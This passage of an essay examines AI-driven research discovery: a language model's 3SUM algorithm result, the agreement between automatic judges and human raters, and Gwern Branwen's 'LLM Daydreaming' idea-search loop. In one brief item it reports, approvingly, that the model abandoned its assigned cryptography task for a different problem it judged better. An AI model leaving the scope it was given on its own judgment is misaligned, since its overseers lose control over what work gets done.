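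Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. Earlier work had shown that both problems can be solved by calculating a small selection of the entries in the product of two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Fast methods for multiplying matrices calculate every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and skips every branch that isn't needed for the selected entries. The hard part is showing that this skips enough branches to save time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar without success, using identities that underlie today's fastest matrix multiplication.

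The ingredients were therefore more than forty years old, and specialists already knew the general strategy, but nobody had found that this particular old identity makes the strategy work. A reviewer who saw only a short proposal to combine Coppersmith's method with the 3SUM problem might well have said that the idea was obvious or that experts had already tried it.

According to the paper, an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography, and asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed an algorithm that solves such problems faster, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens without any human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and a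 model proved the main theorems again in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

This account doesn't attribute the discovery to a request for originality, a persona or a random word, so the discovery isn't evidence for any of the prompting methods. The account also doesn't include the number of ideas the model dropped or the number of open problems on which it made no progress, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

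### Judges with the same tastes

Most open questions have no automatic checker like Lean, so a person or another model has to judge each idea. We can reasonably expect AI to do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

Some evidence suggests the gap is less sharp than that. No program can check a story, yet the judge that Karouzos and colleagues used preferred the trained OLMo models' stories to the base model's almost every time. In the 3SUM session, the model left its assigned task for a better one, a choice no proof checker can make. Many open questions also have parts that someone can check, such as the suggestion that observers in cities measure walking speeds near offices.

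The gap looks more convincing as a claim about selection. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a judge accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones, which would be excellent by the standards of peer review. Out of 10,000 ideas, the judge will accept about 100 bad ones and, most likely, the good one, so fewer than 1% of the accepted ideas are good. Generating more ideas increases the number of good and bad ideas accepted in the same proportion.

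If a second judge is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about one bad idea gets past both judges, and the share of good ideas rises to about 45%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes none of the bad ideas that the first let through. Two language models that learned from similar text and similar ratings are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and if both rate familiar ideas higher, they may both reject the rare idea that the search was meant to find.

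*Artificial Hivemind* also tested how well automatic judges match people. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended queries, and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The language models' scores measured how predictable each response was, which is a kind of familiarity.

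All three kinds of score agreed less well with people when responses were similar in quality, and when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then pushes a model towards one of them. Search has the same problem. If a hundred answers are equally good and the judge consistently scores one kind slightly higher, a program that keeps only the top answer will return that kind every time.

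The drop in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Among responses that people rate almost equally, the ratings differ so little that even an unbiased judge's correlation with them would fall. The average rating is also less precise where people disagree. A fairer test would measure how well half of the raters predict the other half on the same responses, and whether the automatic judges do worse.

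A critic can also undo the generator's work, so Luo and colleagues left fact-checking out of their random-noun method.

### LLM daydreaming

In 2025 Gwern Branwen proposed a system that would run such a search continuously, without waiting for a question. The essay *LLM Daydreaming* starts from a puzzle raised by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why no language model seemed to have made a major discovery, even though the models contained an enormous amount of knowledge and had tens of millions of users. The 3SUM result has since made that premise out of date. Branwen's explanation was that models don't learn from experience after their training ends and run only when someone gives them a task. People, by contrast, get ideas in the shower about things they haven't considered for years.

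The proposed loop has four steps:

1. Draw two pieces of information at random from a store of facts or notes.
2. Ask a model for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question.
3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good results to the store, where later draws can combine them with something else.

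Pairs might be enough because of the last step. If an idea needs three ingredients, the loop can find it in two stages, as long as some pair of them is interesting enough to keep. Each new entry can also be paired with every entry already in the store, so the process doesn't soon run out of material.

Almost all pairs yield nothing useful, and Branwen calls the cost of trying them a "daydreaming tax". He roughly guesses, based on how people think, that background search might take up to 20 times as much computing as ordinary use, and that a good system could cost about 100 times as much per task. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so Branwen suggests that companies could run the search themselves and use the results to train smaller, cheaper models. Competitors would find those ideas hard to copy because they wouldn't know what to ask.

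For example, a store of 10,000 notes has about 50 million pairs. At a thousand tokens per pair, trying them all would take 50 billion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the 3SUM session. If one pair in a million leads to something worthwhile, the store contains 50 good ideas. But a critic that wrongly accepts 1% of the rest would let through 500,000 bad ideas alongside them, and the loop would then feed those back into the store. Branwen warns that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether results should go to an outside reviewer before the system saves them.

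The essay offers sample prompts but no experiment, and says that no language model system worked this way at the time. The closest test in the research on ideas is probably the work of Si and colleagues, whose automatically ranked ideas lost their advantage when researchers tried them out. Their system worked on set topics and kept no growing memory, so it tested only part of the proposal, but that part included the critic, which matters most. A daydreaming system for mathematics could use Lean to reject every faulty proof, but it would still need a way to tell which correct proofs were worth reading.
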